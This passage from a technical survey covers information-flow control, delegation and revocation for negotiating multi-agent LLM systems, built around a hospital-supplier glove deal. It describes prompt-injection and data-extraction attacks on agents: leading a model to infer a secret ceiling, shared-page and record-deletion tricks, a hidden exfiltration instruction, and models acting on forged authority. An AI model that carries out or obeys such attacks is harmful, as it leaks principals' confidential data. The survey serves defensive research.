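The 2017 definition refers to declassification and endorsement steps in the program's code. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, replace it with a definition that depends only on the program's behavior. They compare two sorts of attacker. A, the stronger one, can alter untrusted data using secrets it can't read, as Bob did. A′ can't do this. A program p has nonmalleable information flow if

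for every A there is an A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧

This property requires p's behavior and leaks to be the same with either attacker, so Bob's trick gains him nothing. Kanniwadi and Myers used a proof checker to prove that a set of compile-time checks enforces this property and the older ones. The proofs cover a small programming language with branches and loops, but not what a language model does with its context.

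A language model makes Bob's trick easier because the attacker doesn't need any software. S can write to T, "Our floor is one dollar below the hospital's ceiling." T's model has read the ceiling, so it may fill in $39. If it does, the halfway price before rounding rises from $35.50 to $39.50, and S gains $4 a box even though it hadn't seen the ceiling when it made its offer.

Transparent endorsement would stop this if the labels were right. The model computed $39 from the ceiling, so the number carries the hospital's policy, which bars S from reading it. The checking code must then reject it as the supplier's floor. But if the system copied the label {S: S, T} from S's message, the code would treat the number as an ordinary offer. The code has to base the floor's label on everything the model had read when it wrote the number.

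### Messages with a stated purpose

Recent agent systems control releases in different ways. In *MNC* (minimum-necessary communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an application's developer decides in advance what an agent might say. For each kind of request, the application generates a finite set of candidate messages, ranging from a full explanation to a bare receipt. A validator discards any candidate that breaks the rules or doesn't give the recipient what it needs. The system then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk.

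Each message comes with a contract that states its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime, where it may go next, and whether anyone may store it in memory. A monitor enforces the contract at every later step. Anything derived from the message may have a stricter contract but never a looser one. For example, an agent that knows why its user is busy on Tuesday sends the meeting coordinator only a time that works, and the coordinator can't forward or save it.

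Xu and colleagues tested MNC on 200 of MAGPIE's negotiation scenarios with each of three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much better attackers guessed a protected fact when they could see the agents' internal messages as well as the public result. The strongest attacker gained 32.6 percentage points when agents shared freely, but only 3.5 with MNC. Task success rose from 37.3% to 56.7% with MNC. Models this small may do better with shorter messages, so the increase might not carry over to current models.

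Most of the privacy gain came from restricting the form of the messages, since a comparison method that sent only receipts also held the attacker to 3.5 points. The contracts mattered more after delivery. Xu and colleagues gave each method the same text to send, then attempted forbidden forwarding, logging and storage. A method that only rewrites text let 99.9% of these attempts through, as one would expect, while MNC let through 0.4%.

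A harder set of 400 tasks required some private evidence, so a receipt wasn't always enough. MNC completed 68.4% of them and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. Adding a trusted broker that could do the private computation raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%, but the system sent 41.6% of cases to the broker. H and S have no broker they both trust. The contracts have a similar limitation, because they bind T only if T's servers run the monitor.

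MNC leaves less to the agent's model than most systems do, but someone still has to write the candidates, the validator and the risk estimate. Xu and colleagues allow the risk estimate to be a set of rules or a learned model. In a test of 50 scenarios, agents succeeded 64% of the time when they wrote their own messages freely and 100% of the time when code assembled the messages from authorized fields.

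### One approval for one message

*Agent libOS* instead asks a person to approve an exact message. If a sensitive message needs an exception and the recipient's rule allows one, the system creates a release for that message alone. The release is tied to the sending process, the recipient, a fingerprint of the content, the versions and labels of the source data, and a deadline. The process can use it once and can't pass it on. The source data keeps its labels, so the next message needs its own check.

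If a person approves "We can take delivery on 12 May" and S then persuades the agent to add the ceiling, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval is void. If a crash leaves the system unable to tell whether the message went out, it treats the release as used and doesn't resend. Approval to send sensitive data doesn't endorse untrusted data, which has to pass a separate integrity check.

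No model can grant such a release, although an optional classifier may flag concerns. S's text can still influence what the agent's model proposes and how it words the proposal, so a robust decision would require a person to judge the message independently of the agent's reasons for sending it.

In Agent libOS's own evaluation, all 33 test tasks succeeded, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials in 119 checks of each kind. All 12 workflows in a separate set run with real models were safe and useful. These evaluations are small, and they test whether the software enforces its rules, not whether a person approves the right messages. Agent libOS also does not try to stop a trusted recipient from forwarding the data.

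### Consent, with a second model as judge

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FlowSeal, which combines the owner's consent with a separate model that judges content. Code outside the agent intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. If the recipient is neither trusted nor blocked, the judge receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, and returns "safe" or "blocked". When the judge blocks a message, the agent can ask the data's owner for permission to share particular records with that recipient.

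The paper describes three attacks that persuade an agent to disclose data without seeming to ask for it:

- an attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page
- an attacker mixes real and invented records and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, so that whatever remains is true
- an attacker asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page asks for the details.

The table gives the percentage of sensitive items that leaked. The comparison condition uses a detailed prompt that instructs the agent to verify identities and obtain consent.

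| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Deleting wrong records | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Separate channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt and 75.9% for the most useful alternative. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the record-deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items past another model-based checker and none past FlowSeal.

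These results depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that allowed everything, leaks through the shared page rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The paper proves that protected data can't reach an unauthorized recipient unless the judge wrongly answers "safe", but the interceptor guarantees only that the judge runs, not that its answer is correct. The judge can miss paraphrases, and it sometimes blocks text that merely mentions a record by name.

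Keeping the judge out of the conversation removes much of an attacker's influence, but S can still shape the proposed message, which the judge reads. An instruction hidden in that message might affect the verdict, and the paper leaves this kind of attack out of scope. The judge is also supposed to block anything derived from a protected record. The price in the glove plan is derived from the ceiling, so the judge couldn't approve the plan without H's consent.

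| System | Who or what approves a release | What depends on model judgment |
|---|---|---|
| MNC | Rules and candidate messages supplied by the application | The risk estimate, if it is a learned model |
| Agent libOS | A person, for one exact message | What the agent proposes to send |
| FlowSeal | The judge, or the owner if the judge blocks the message | Whether the text reveals a protected record |

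### Many small releases

A release that is harmless once may reveal too much when repeated. On the first order, rounding let S narrow the hospital's ceiling only to between $34 and $43. If H keeps the same ceiling and S knows T's method, S can state floors of $36, $34 and $35 on the next three orders. The rounded prices will be $40, $35 and $40, and $40 is the only whole-dollar ceiling that fits all four results. Every release follows H's rule, and S chooses only the floor, which H has agreed to endorse.

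Checking messages one at a time can't detect this. The FlowSeal paper suggests a similar attack on its own system, in which an attacker splits one fact across several messages that each look harmless to the judge. In Agent libOS, the person approving a message would have to remember what earlier ones revealed.

One version of MNC keeps a running account. If r̂(h) is the estimated risk of everything disclosed so far, sending a further message d costs

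ΔR(d) = max{0, r̂(h + d) − r̂(h)}

and the total cost may not exceed a budget B. A message that reveals nothing new is free, while one that completes a pattern can be expensive even if it looks trivial by itself.

Xu and colleagues varied the budget, with 600 runs at each setting. "Attacker's gain" is again how much seeing internal messages improves the attacker's guessing, in percentage points.

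| Budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain | Runs where the system declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% |

Raising the budget above 1.0 gave attackers more without helping the agents complete more tasks. No run exceeded its budget, but this guarantees only that the estimated risk stayed within the limit. An estimator that doesn't detect that S's sequence of floors is a search for the ceiling would underestimate the risk of each price. H would also need to count what it tells S together with what it tells anyone who might pass information to S.

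### Asking a person

Human approval works only if people answer requests, and do so carefully. In the default setup of FlowSeal's tests, the simulated owners ignored every request for consent, so blocking everything that needed approval reduced completed tasks to zero.

The researchers also ran a version in which the owner would agree to share the data when asked. FlowSeal made 0.71 consent requests per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for four other defenses, partly because it didn't ask when it should have. It delivered the data in only 32.7% of cases, while the others did so in 61.0% to 85.6%.

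Like Prudentia's approval counts, these figures measure how often a system interrupts someone, but not approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests and click yes.

Exact approvals are the most vulnerable to this problem. If H's agent sends S twenty messages that each need an exception, Agent libOS's method requires twenty decisions, and a tired purchasing manager may not notice that one message includes the ceiling. The hospital could instead approve one narrow rule, such as releasing the rounded price, quantities and dates of any order below a certain value, and let a small program apply it. The manager would then make one careful decision before S had sent anything, but the program would need standing authority to act for the hospital.

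## Delegation and revocation when principals disagree about trust

A grant of authority, such as the one this release program would need, can also change who may read labeled data. When q delegates its authority to p, p acts for q, written p ≽ q. Suppose the hospital labels a contract {H: Buyers}, where Buyers is a principal that represents its purchasing staff. Anyone who acts for Buyers may read the contract, so the hospital can give a new buyer access by adding one delegation instead of relabeling its files.

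The label's text stays the same, but its meaning changes with every delegation. This is harmless as long as the hospital controls all the delegations. But if a buyer lets somebody else act for them, that person also counts as a reader under Myers and Liskov's rules. In *Flow-Limited Authorization*, Arden, Liu and Myers (2015) examined what goes wrong when partly trusted principals can change delegations. They found three weaknesses and argue that almost all earlier decentralized systems, including Jif, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, have them to some degree.

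### Bob, Acme and Rival

Bob works for Acme, which labels its trade secrets {Acme: Emp}. Emp stands for Acme's employees and has delegated to Bob, so Bob ≽ Emp. A competitor, Rival, entices Bob to leak the secrets. Bob has no authority to loosen Acme's policy, but he does control who acts for Bob, so he delegates to Rival. Acts-for is transitive:

Rival ≽ Bob and Bob ≽ Emp, so Rival ≽ Emp

Acme's system now treats Rival as an employee and will relabel the secrets from {Acme: Emp} to {Acme: Rival}. Under the rules, any program may tighten a label, and this change counts as tightening because Rival could already read the data. Arden and colleagues call this the delegation loophole. It has the same effect as a declassification that Acme never authorized.

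No label system prevents Bob from memorizing a secret and repeating it over the phone. But the labels are supposed to stop Bob's programs from sending files to Rival, and with the loophole, Acme's own machines send them.

A user can also keep access to data after revocation by relabeling a copy beforehand. Suppose Acme's client list carries the label {Acme: Emp}. Bob, an employee, expects Acme to fire him, so he copies the list to a file labeled {Acme: Bob}. The system allows this because Bob is an employee and the new label has fewer readers. When Acme fires Bob, Emp withdraws its delegation and he loses access to the original, but he keeps access to the copy because its label names him directly. Arden and colleagues call this a poaching attack.

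Both attacks relabel data with a label that the system treats as tighter, which earlier systems considered safe for anyone to do. Delegations make this unsafe because the system relies on them to decide which label is tighter. To close the loophole, the system must ignore delegations that the data's owner doesn't trust. To prevent poaching, it must also refuse relabeling requests that the owner doesn't trust.

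The third weakness is that checking who acts for whom can leak information. In a distributed system, no machine stores all the delegations, so machines have to query one another, and a query may reveal a secret. Suppose T queries an outside directory only when the hospital is short of gloves, to check whether a courier may handle the hospital's emergency orders. Whoever runs the directory can infer the shortage from the query.

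The answer to an authorization request can also leak private information. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, by Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, gives the example of a social network where only Bob's friends may see his photos or his friend list. If the site refuses to show Alice a photo, she learns that she isn't on the list. If she can also find out who else may see the photos, she can reconstruct the whole list.

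### Principals and labels in one algebra

Arden, Liu and Myers address this with the Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM), which uses the same expressions for principals and labels. FLAM splits the authority of each principal p into p→, the authority to read p's data, and p←, the authority to influence it. If the hospital delegates only H→ to T, T can read the hospital's data but can't change it or make decisions in the hospital's name.

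Data may flow from p to q, written p ⊑ q, under this condition:

p ⊑ q if and only if q→ ∧ p← ≽ p→ ∧ q←

In other words, p must trust q to protect its secrets, and q must trust data from p. The join of two labels follows from the same algebra. For the glove plan it is

H ⊔ S = (H ∧ S)→ ∧ (H ∨ S)←

Reading the plan requires the authority of both companies, and either one may have influenced it. The "and"/"or" formulas give the plan a similar label.

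FLAM also lets an owner keep control of a principal that it names in a policy. The principal Acme:Bob represents Bob, but Bob's delegations carry over to Acme:Bob only if Acme allows them. Acme:Emp represents the employee group in the same way.

Every delegation has its own label, which records who may learn of it and who vouches for it. When Bob delegates to Rival, the delegation carries the label Bob←, so it is public and only Bob vouches for it. A dishonest machine can store any delegation, including one that gives it authority over everybody, but others won't rely on that delegation beyond the machine's own authority.

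A request to check whether p acts for q takes the form

D; c; pc; ℓ ⊢ p ≽ q

D contains the delegations and c is the machine looking for a proof. The label pc records who influenced the request and who may learn of it, and ℓ limits which delegations the proof may use. Ordinary access checks can use this form. To relabel data, the system needs a stricter, "robust" proof, which depends on the voice of q, written ∇(q). This is the integrity a principal needs to influence where q's data may go. The voice of Acme→, for example, is Acme←, so reading Acme's secrets doesn't give anybody a say in who else reads them. A robust proof that p ≽ q has three main conditions:

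- everyone whose delegations the proof uses has enough authority to speak for q
- whoever influenced the request also has that authority
- anyone who can speak for p's secrets can speak for q's.

The loophole fails the first condition, because the proof that Rival is an employee needs a delegation that only Bob vouches for. Poaching fails the second, because Bob influenced the request to relabel the client list. The third condition would block the request even if Acme's system made it without Bob's influence, because putting the list under Bob's label would let him control what happens to it, and Acme trusts him only to read it.

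To limit leaks, a machine may forward an authorization check only to machines that it can prove are trusted with the question and whose answers have enough integrity. The answer inherits the restrictions on every delegation used to reach it. Robust authorization guarantees that attackers can neither influence an authorization decision beyond their authority nor learn confidential trust relationships. Robust declassification similarly limits an attacker's influence over the release of information.

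### Proofs, searches and what the user has to do

Arden and colleagues wrote FLAM's rules in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to verify robust authorization. They also verified a lemma which implies that an untrusted request can't use changeable delegations to relabel data. These proofs assume that principals that always act for each other count as the same principal. The 2015 paper leaves connecting robust authorization to noninterference for later work.

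The prototype answers a request by searching for a proof. It works backward from the claim, trying each rule that could establish it and then trying to prove what that rule requires. If the search succeeds, the prototype answers "yes" and returns a proof that others can check. Answering "no" takes longer because the prototype must first try every possible way to prove the claim.

The prototype stores earlier results to save work. If a search stops to avoid a loop, it hasn't shown that the claim is false, so the prototype records the claim as unfinished, along with what must be proved before the search can make progress. The prototype also assumes that delegations don't change during the search.

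FLAM requires users to decide who may know about each delegation and who vouches for it, which a plain acts-for list does not. Bob can no longer give his assistant access to Acme's files on his own authority, even for a good reason. The system may also refuse a legitimate request because checking it would require querying a machine that isn't trusted to see the query.

Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues later built on FLAM in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*. The paper describes the Flow-Limited Authorization Calculus (FLAC), a small programming language whose compiler can verify code that creates and uses delegations. One example is a commitment scheme, which S could use to fix its floor before seeing T's price and reveal the floor later without being able to change it. Flame, a Haskell library, implements FLAC's rules.

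Hirsch and colleagues developed FLAFOL, a logic that can express richer policies, including what one principal believes about another's beliefs. They proved a noninterference theorem for it, along with their other results, in 18,384 lines of Coq. FLAFOL doesn't yet come with a programming language.

### An agent hires an agent

Suppose T, the planning agent, wants a forecast of glove demand and hires a forecasting agent, F, from another company. T's company lets F act for T so that F can fetch the data it needs. The hospital's ceiling is labeled {H: H, T}, so F may now read it. F may also read the supplier's floor for the same reason. Neither H nor S approved F, and they may not know it exists.

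This is the delegation loophole, although nobody means any harm. Bob had to be enticed, but an agent may hire a sub-agent because that makes the task easier. Agents copy data just as routinely. Suppose the hospital gives planners access through a role, with the label {H: Planners}, and T saves the ceiling in a memory labeled {H: T}. If the hospital later removes T from the role, T keeps the copy.

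T's model would have difficulty meeting FLAM's conditions. Once the model has read messages from S, its request to add F as a reader lacks the integrity needed to relabel the hospital's data, so the hospital would have to approve F separately.

A2A doesn't give the hospital enough information to make that decision. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) converts version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then looks for attacks by participants who follow every rule and turn on every optional protection. A language model proposed and screened candidate attacks, and 11 vulnerabilities remained after manual review.

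The most relevant of these is the loss of identity across several hops. Each agent can identify only its direct caller. Suppose F passes part of its work to another agent, G, which needs a login for a database. G's authorization request goes back through F and T to the hospital. Nothing in it identifies G, so it appears to come from T. If the hospital supplies the login, F can keep and reuse it.

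T also can't be sure that F is good at forecasting. An agent card lists whatever skills its publisher claims, and a signature on the card confirms only who published it. A dishonest F could advertise a skill it lacks, collect the data and return an invented forecast.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that each message carry a signed record of who started the task and which agents have handled it. They also propose tying credentials to their intended users, so that F can't reuse G's login. In a formal model of A2A, adding this record removes the identity problem. The protocol's maintainers are working with the team on fixes.

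With such a record, the hospital would know about F and G but couldn't reject them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a rule that would let it do so. A data owner limits what any of the recipient's sub-agents may obtain, and the recipient can tighten that limit but not loosen it. The hospital could thus let T read the ceiling price and forbid T's sub-agents to fetch it. Nobody has evaluated the design, and it restricts only what a sub-agent can request from the access system, so T could still put "$40" in its instructions to F.

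### Authority that only shrinks

Most proposals for agents let the party that delegates decide how much to hand over, as long as it doesn't exceed what it has. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, build a monitor on this principle. Each grant of authority names a holder, a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. An agent can pass on part of its grant under these conditions:

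- purpose(child) falls within purpose(parent)
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant allows it to transform the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside address. The monitor blocks the transfer because the worker's grant doesn't include that address, and the worker can't create a sub-agent with permission to send there either.

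The monitor blocked all 45 attacks in a basic test, but any correct implementation would have done so, because each attack involved a request outside the grant. A monitor is still necessary because one small open model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and another did so in 44.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the granted authority. DelegateGuard let three through, as did a simple list of allowed destinations and a basic label check that recorded neither the holder nor the chain of delegations. A filter that searched outgoing text for a secret marker stopped all 26 but blocked four of five legitimate messages. In ten other cases, a worker continued after its task had been canceled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

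All three leaks went through a public comment on a code review, which the worker was allowed to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can't prevent such leaks. If it permits a harmless message to a visible destination, it also permits a secret one with the same labels. The glove deal has the same problem, because T must be able to send S a price derived from the ceiling, and a grant that allows this would also let T send the ceiling itself.

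The security of the grants also depends on whoever writes the first one. Adding a single outside destination "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeed.

None of the five conditions restricts who the new holder is, which is the most important omission for the delegation loophole. The hospital could forbid sub-agents by setting the depth to zero, or it could list as destinations the agents that may receive its data. But all the authority in a chain comes from one user's task. If that user is the hospital, the supplier has no grant of its own with which to restrict the use of its floor.

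In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examine how much of this existing tools provide. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and derive eight requirements. For example, each delegation must be traceable to a human and can only narrow authority, stolen credentials must not work elsewhere, and software outside the model must make the decisions.

By default, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements. MCP's authorization rules meet some of them in part, but don't narrow authority at each hop or trace a delegation from agent to agent. None of the nine identity and authorization standards in the comparison meets all eight. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running it, but assessed CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill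 this gap.

The proposed solution is a broker of about 160 lines of code. At each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the previous one and works only for the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

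These are good results for a company that runs all its own agents, but they don't settle who would run the broker for H, S and T. The broker protects its tokens with a single secret key, and anyone who has the key can create a token for any action. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) demonstrated this kind of risk in a simulated healthcare reimbursement among four parties. An intermediary that held the shared key could change the authority recorded in a request and still produce valid evidence for it. Mutually distrusting companies would each need to sign delegations with a key that nobody else has, much as in DStar's certificates.

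### Requiring several signatures

With separate keys, a system can require several principals to approve a delegation. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that agent systems tend to merge: which agents can deliver a message, which principals must sign before an action is allowed, and which agents can request the action from a tool. An agent that forwards an approval doesn't need the right to sign it.

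They call the smallest number of signers who could together authorize an action on a false claim its authority cut:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all sets Q of signers who may authorize x

κ is 1 for a rule that needs one signature, and 2 for a rule that needs both of two named signers or any two of three. This assumes that each signer controls its own key and that honest signers don't approve claims they can't support.

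Joint signing could close the delegation loophole if T needed signatures from both H and S before F could read data derived from their figures. But the authority cut alone doesn't show whether owners can block the sharing of their own data. The rules "H and S" and "any two of H, S and T" both have a cut of 2, but under the second, S and T could share the hospital's ceiling over its objection.

The experiments show why a tool has to check the signatures itself. When the signatures were invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool refused all of these requests, as its design guarantees.

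Valid signatures can also mislead a model. In a smaller study, an authenticated delegation made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim. The delegation had about the same effect on true claims, so the models were responding to apparent authority and couldn't tell which claims were true. A forged or careless approval from S could persuade T's model in the same way, and if S is a valid signer, the tool would also accept S's signature.

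Extra signatures may also make a system less useful. When any two of three signers could approve, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

### Taking authority back

Revoking a delegation seems simple if each agent has one source of authority. DelegateGuard, for example, cancels a grant together with everything delegated from it. But an agent may have several sources. Suppose both T and another planner have hired F. If T ends its contract, F should lose the access it had through T and keep what it has through the other planner.

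Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from trusted principals. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it. Removing the delegation e from the graph G should therefore revoke

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that had a path before and have none afterward. Canceling everything downstream of e would also cut off agents that still have another path. Canceling only the agents in one company's records could miss agents that depend on e but belong to other companies.

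Handling simultaneous revocations separately can also fail. If T and the other planner revoke their delegations to F at the same time, each revocation considered alone leaves F a path through the other delegation. A system that merely combines the two results revokes nothing, although F should have no authority left.

Liu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, an agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8, agents from different operators shared a source. VERA preserved the authority of all 320 shared agents that would have lost it if everything downstream had simply been cancelled. Each operator signs its own delegations, so a company can check the result without asking a central service. But the rule applies only when any one path is enough. If the plan needs approval from both H and S, losing either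 should stop the work, and Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different formula.

Revocation is also harder when work is already under way. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules an authorized data export, and the company then revokes the grant to that agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if the agent also has permission from another source. To check this, the system needs a record of who granted what, because a list of current permissions could look the same whether or not it does. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that canceling every sub-agent's authority may still miss a message or a prepared transaction that has already left the group. The system has to finish, block or reauthorize such work separately.

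These methods determine which agents lose their authority, but they don't prevent poaching or find copies that an agent saved under a different label. FLAM prevents the relabeling, provided the machine that holds the data enforces FLAM's rules. Once the ceiling is on a server that T's company controls, the hospital can block further access to its own system by revoking authority, but it can't erase what T has stored.

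### What a record of delegations reveals

| Proposal | Delegation loophole | Poaching | Leaks from checking trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | Ignores delegations that the owner doesn't trust | Refuses the relabeling | Limits who sees questions and answers |
| DelegateGuard | Narrows authority, but the parent chooses the sub-agent | Stops later actions, not copying | Not addressed |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Narrows authority, without asking each data owner | Stops later actions, not copying | The broker's operator sees every request |
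| Joint signing (Zhu and colleagues) | Prevents it if every owner must sign | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| VERA | Not addressed | Updates authority, not copies | Those checking see part of the delegation graph |
| Signed record for A2A | Shows who the sub-agents are | Not addressed | Can reveal clients and suppliers |

Leaks from checking trust get the least attention in the agent proposals, and better records may make them worse. With the signed record that Lotfi and colleagues propose, F would learn that the hospital is T's client. G might learn this too, and also that T gets its forecasts from F. A supplier could use such records to find out which hospitals are planning large orders.

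DelegateGuard's explanations for its refusals raise a similar concern, because a sub-agent told that a grant was revoked learns something about the relationship between the companies above it. Tran-Truong and colleagues want agents to use these explanations to find another way to do the task, but they recognize that the explanations must not expose sensitive labels to untrusted sub-agents.

FLAM would let the hospital label its delegation so that only H and T may learn of it. T could then use the delegation without telling F who the client is, but F couldn't check the delegation and would have to trust T's claim that the hospital had authorized the work.

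## Enforcing labels between machines run by different organizations

The label on the hospital's $40 ceiling is a few bytes stored next to the number. While both are on the hospital's machines, software that the hospital controls reads and enforces the label. Once the hospital's agent, H, sends them to the planning company's agent, T, the label restricts use of the ceiling only if T's server checks it, and the people who run that server can delete the label. The hospital can't protect the figure after sending it, so it needs a reason to trust the server first.

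### How DStar sends a message

DStar, the 2008 system that extended category labels to networks, lets the owner of each category decide which machines to trust with it. Every machine runs an exporter, the only program there that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. Each message has its own label and may travel only if

L(sender) ⊑ L(message) ⊑ L(receiver)

Here L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that data labeled L₁ can flow to L₂, and each end may ignore the categories it owns. Zeldovich and colleagues gave messages their own labels because a distributed system can't observe processes on two machines at the same moment. The message's label lets the sender's machine check the left half of the rule and the receiver's machine check the right half.

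Suppose the hospital's agent sends T the ceiling with the secrecy label {h}, where h is a category that the hospital owns.

1. The operating system on the hospital's machine confirms that the agent may send data labeled {h}. If the agent has also taken on a category that it doesn't own, the message's label must include that category too.
2. The hospital's exporter checks for proof that h's owner trusts T's exporter with h. Without proof, it doesn't send the message.
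3. The hospital's exporter encrypts the message and sends it to T's exporter.
4. T's exporter passes the message to the planner only if the planner's label contains h or the planner owns h.

The two exporters enforce the whole rule between them, provided both are honest.

The proof in step 2 is a signed certificate. Each exporter's trust set consists of the categories whose owners trust that exporter. A program that creates a category automatically adds it to the trust set of its machine's exporter. To add h to the trust set of T's exporter, the hospital has its exporter sign a certificate that names h, T's public key and an expiry date.

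DStar puts the public key of the exporter that created a category inside the category's name. Anyone who has the name h can therefore check the hospital's signature without the usual step of asking an authority whose key should have made it. The companies don't need a common authority to issue names or keys.

An exporter with h in its trust set can also sign a certificate extending that trust to another exporter, which must present the whole chain of certificates back to h's creator. T's company could therefore admit the forecasting company's machine without asking the hospital, much as in the delegation loophole. Zeldovich and colleagues acknowledge that trusting an exporter with a category has the same security implications as granting it ownership of the category. The hospital can let T read the ceiling without letting T release it on a single machine, but between machines this restriction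 depends on T's exporter being honest.

### No lookups and no receipts

DStar sends certificates along with the messages that need them, so an exporter never has to contact another machine to check a credential. Such a query could leak a secret. For example, if T consults a directory about emergency couriers only when the hospital is short of gloves, the query reveals the shortage. Looking up a network address could leak information in the same way, so each exporter signs a certificate containing its current address and broadcasts it on the local network, and other exporters store it for later use. Zeldovich and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network would probably need a partly trusted directory service.

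DStar also doesn't confirm delivery. Suppose the labels let H send to T but forbid T to send anything back. If H received a receipt for each message, T could signal one bit per message by accepting or refusing it. Where the labels allow traffic both ways, ordinary library code can add replies. Negotiating agents would use such replies constantly, so omitting receipts would benefit them mainly when one side may only listen.

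Some leaks remain. An observer on the network can see that an encrypted packet passed and where it went, and malicious code could use this to signal to another machine.

### A tax-form service for employers that don't trust each other

DStar's main example is a website that turns payroll records into tax forms. Each employer can run its own data server. An employer may trust the website to produce one employee's form, but it trusts nobody else with the records of all its employees.

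When an employee logs in, the website's front-end server sends the password to a program on the employer's data server. If the password is correct, the employer's exporter signs a certificate to trust the front end with that employee's categories for a few minutes. The front end extends this trust to an application server. The code that produces the form runs there and fetches the employee's records. The result goes back through the front end to the employee's browser.

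In the prototype, the code that produces the form, which has more than 680,000 lines, runs with the employee's secrecy category in its label but doesn't own that category. Even a malicious version could therefore send its output only to the same employee's browser, though it could still fill the form with garbage. The employer does have to rely on the exporters, which have about 3,700 lines each. If an attacker takes over one of the website's machines, only employees who are using that machine or recently used it are at risk. The machine can't prolong its access, because every chain of certificates includes the employer's short-lived one.

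This works well because a tax form needs records from only one employer. The glove plan needs secrets from both the hospital and the supplier, S, so both must trust T's exporter. Whoever controls T's machine can read both figures. Short-lived certificates and a separate category for each deal would limit how many deals a dishonest exporter could expose, but they wouldn't protect the current one.

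### Letting a compiler choose the machines

DStar decides whether to trust a machine when a program sends a message. A compiler can make that decision before any data moves. *Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality* (Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues, 2001) presented a way to do this, called secure program partitioning. One proposed use is a purchasing system in which a buyer and a supplier negotiate and both have figures to keep secret.

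The programmer writes the whole computation as a single program, with Myers and Liskov's labels on its data. Each principal signs a declaration of which machines it trusts to keep its secrets and which it trusts to compute correctly. A tool called Jif/split then divides the program among the machines. It may place a statement on machine h only if

C(L_in) ⊑ C_h and I_h ⊑ I(L_out)

L_in is the join of the labels on everything the statement reads, and C(L_in) is the confidentiality part of L_in. C_h is the most restrictive confidentiality label the machine may handle. The second condition compares I_h, which records who trusts data from the machine, with the integrity that the statement's results require.

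If no machine meets both conditions, the tool reports which condition failed instead of splitting the program. The line that computes the glove price reads the hospital's ceiling and the supplier's floor, so it needs a machine that both trust with their secrets. If the only machines available are their own, and neither trusts the other's, the tool can't split the program.

The tool can also find less obvious leaks. In the paper's main example, Alice has two values and lets Bob choose one, but Bob doesn't want Alice to learn his choice. If the program looks at Bob's choice and then fetches the value from Alice's machine, the request reveals his choice to Alice. The tool rejects this version. A safe version copies both values to a third machine before looking at the choice, and both Alice and Bob must trust that machine with their secrets.

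Because a hostile machine may ignore the program it received, the other machines also check its requests at run time. They send data only to machines that are allowed to hold it, and a less trusted machine needs a one-time token to start privileged code on another machine. If an attacker subverts a machine, the only data at risk belongs to principals who declared that they trust that machine. Zheng, Chong and colleagues later combined partitioning with replication in *Using Replication and Partitioning to Build Secure Distributed Systems*.

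Liu, George and colleagues, in *Fabric*, extended this approach to an open network that any machine may join. One of their examples is a patient record that two medical institutions both need to read and update. A machine n may store an object whose owner p permits q to read it only if

n ≽ p or n ≽ q

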